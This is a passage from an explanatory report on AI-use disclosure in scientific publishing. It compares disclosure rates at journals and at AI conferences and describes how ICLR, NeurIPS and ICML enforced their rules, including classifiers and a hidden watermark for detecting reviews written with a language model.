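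Wolfrath and colleagues used a classifier that flagged 195 of the articles, including 11.3% of those from March 2025. Only six of the 195 disclosed AI use. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about 70 of the flags would be false, but still only about 5% of the correctly flagged articles would have disclosed AI use.

Disclosure rates are much higher at computer science conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference.

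| Venue | How authors disclose | Papers counted | Disclosure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, from 2023 | Varies; 30% have no policy | Published | 0.1% | He and Bu |
| Engineering journals outside Elsevier, 2025 | Varies | Published | 1.3% | Cokyasar |
| Elsevier engineering journals, 2025 | Separate declaration in the paper | Published | 7.0% | Cokyasar |
| JAMA Network, 2023–2025 | Mandatory question | Submitted | 2.7% | Perlis and colleagues |
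| BMJ Group, 2024 | Mandatory question | Submitted | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
| EMNLP 2025 | Checklist or main text | Accepted | 40% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| ICLR 2026 | Main text and submission form | Submitted | 64% | Mohapatra and Pruthi |

ICLR had the most demanding rule, requiring authors to disclose any use of a language model both in the paper and on the submission form, with desk rejection (rejection without full review) as a possible penalty. The rule may have increased disclosure, but it can't explain the whole gap between conferences and medical journals, because the journals also require authors to answer a question about AI use. Computer scientists are probably more comfortable with AI and use it more. The ICLR papers are also more recent than most of the medical manuscripts.

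Fear of detection can't explain many of ICLR's disclosures either. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that a classifier labeled 61% of the submissions mostly or entirely human-written. If 64% of the same papers disclosed AI use, at least 25% of the papers disclosed it even though a classifier would have detected little or no AI-generated text.

### Formulaic statements

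A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee that readers learn much. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions. Overlap in authorship didn't explain the repetition, and the classifier Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated. According to the statement, a language model helped with wording and grammar but not with ideas, methods or experiments, and the authors take full responsibility. This could be true of all 95 papers, but readers can't tell whether any of the authors adapted the statement to what they had done.

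The 95 papers are less than 1% of those with a disclosure, so outright copying was rare, though vague disclosures were more common. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI generates synthetic data, develops theory or proposes hypotheses, and rarely necessary when it improves readability. Yet 96.5% of ICLR's disclosures mentioned editing the paper, and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Editing may be a much more common use of AI, and authors may also be more willing to admit to it.

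ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* makes a disclosure section mandatory for 2027 and lists the tasks authors must report, including proposing hypotheses, assisting with proofs and interpreting results. Its template asks authors to name the listed tasks for which they did not use AI. The template will probably make statements look even more alike, but an author who hides a listed use would have to falsely state that they did not use AI for that task, instead of just omitting it.

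Requiring more detail also makes honest disclosure harder. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) describes an editors' panel where one speaker called for authors to report the tool, version, prompts and dates of use. A researcher in the audience had consulted many models in about 100 interactions and could no longer reconstruct them all. Mirończuk (2026) argues in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that disclosure shows how authors used a model but not whether they understand the resulting claims well enough to defend them.

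### Rejecting papers

Conferences have penalised AI use more openly than journals, but seldom just because a disclosure statement was missing. After submissions for its 2026 conference had closed, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. It used classifiers only to select papers for closer inspection and promised to act only on concrete evidence.

In practice, that evidence was mostly references to publications that don't exist. At least three people reviewed each paper with suspect references, and the authors could appeal. ICLR (2026) rejected 779 papers, or 4%, for all procedural and content violations, and doesn't report how many had failed to disclose AI use. An author who left out the statement but checked the references probably ran little risk.

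NeurIPS, another large AI conference, relied much more on a classifier. For its 2026 position papers, it limited AI use to copy-editing and similar minor changes, and required authors to state how they had used it. The organisers ran the classifier Pangram on the submissions and rejected 178 (18.4%) with no ordinary right of appeal. For another 123, they asked authors to prove that they had followed the rule, for instance with earlier drafts.

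The score at which a paper was excluded was 0.9 if its authors had disclosed using AI, but 0.5 if they had denied it or declared nothing. The organisers cite audits in which Pangram's false-positive rate was below 0.1%. Their own test on 159 papers from before ChatGPT produced no false flags, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had stronger evidence when it punished reviewers. In 2026 it banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them for limited help. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to accept the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban broke it in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The violation rate under the ban must have been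 higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI.

ICML requires authors to supply a reviewer for their submission. It rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions, because those reviewers had broken the ban on using language models in reviews. It also deleted those reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers who had used a language model in more than half of their reviews.

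The organisers hid a watermark in the submitted papers rather than use a classifier. If a language model helped to write a review, the watermark could leave a recognisable trace in it, and a person checked every flagged review. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false flag among all the reviews under the ban at 0.01%, low enough to support a severe penalty. But reviewers could easily get around the check, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so it probably caught only the most careless reviewers.

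ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned reviewers that they could lose their own submissions. If a language model saves a reviewer five hours, and having a paper rejected is as bad as losing 200 hours of work, a 2.5% chance of being caught should be enough to deter the reviewer. Many of the 506 reviewers must have thought their chance was lower than that, or not thought about it at all. ICML's next round of reviews will be a better test of deterrence, because everyone will know that ICML enforces the penalty.

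### Why researchers stay silent

He and Bu suggest that authors may not disclose AI use because they don't know the rules, are unsure which uses count, or worry that editors and reviewers will think less of their work. Authors may also stay silent because they don't expect anyone to find out.

Ignorance of the rule is the easiest of these explanations to test. It probably accounts for some of the nondisclosure at journals that mention the rule only in their guidelines, and Elsevier's higher disclosure rate is consistent with that. It can't explain much at the BMJ and JAMA journals, which require an answer about AI use for every manuscript. The person answering may not know whether a co-author used AI, but AlFayyad and colleagues found that each additional author lowered the odds of disclosure by only 1%.

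The disclosure rates at the BMJ journals still look far too low. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a classifier on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024 and 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT, so nearly all the 2024 flags were probably right. The paper doesn't report how many authors disclosed AI use. But if authors at the BMJ journals used AI about as much, at least three-quarters of those who used it answered no when asked whether they had.

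Uncertainty about what counts as AI use may explain some of those answers. An author who had AI correct the grammar may not think of it as "using AI", and the computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey disagreed widely about what needs disclosing. Yet ICLR authors disclosed grammar help in large numbers, so uncertainty doesn't always stop people from disclosing. JAMA's question also explicitly mentions editing, which leaves less room for misunderstanding.

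Some evidence suggests that stigma discourages disclosure. Schilke and Reimann's experiments, described earlier, found that disclosing AI use reduces trust. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors rejected manuscripts with AI text more often before peer review, although weak manuscripts may be more likely to contain AI text. But AlFayyad and colleagues found no link between disclosure and a journal's acceptance rate or impact factor. If authors hid AI use mainly to avoid rejection, they should disclose less at selective journals, where acceptance is worth more.

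A low risk of detection can't by itself keep authors from disclosing AI use, because those with nothing to gain from hiding it have no reason to. ICLR authors disclosed AI use even though they had little fear of being caught. When authors expect disclosure to hurt them, a low risk of detection lets them avoid that harm by not disclosing. In a small example of a rule without visible enforcement, the cancer journals banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. The number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 and then began to climb again.

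Existing data don't show whether authors fail to disclose AI use because of stigma or because they are unlikely to be caught, since no study has changed one factor while holding the other constant. A journal could test this by randomly varying its submission form. Some authors would read that reviewers won't see their answer, others would read that the journal audits a share of the answers, and others would get a precise list of the uses they must disclose. If the promise of confidentiality raised disclosure most, stigma would be the main obstacle. If the audit notice raised it most, authors were probably counting on not getting caught.
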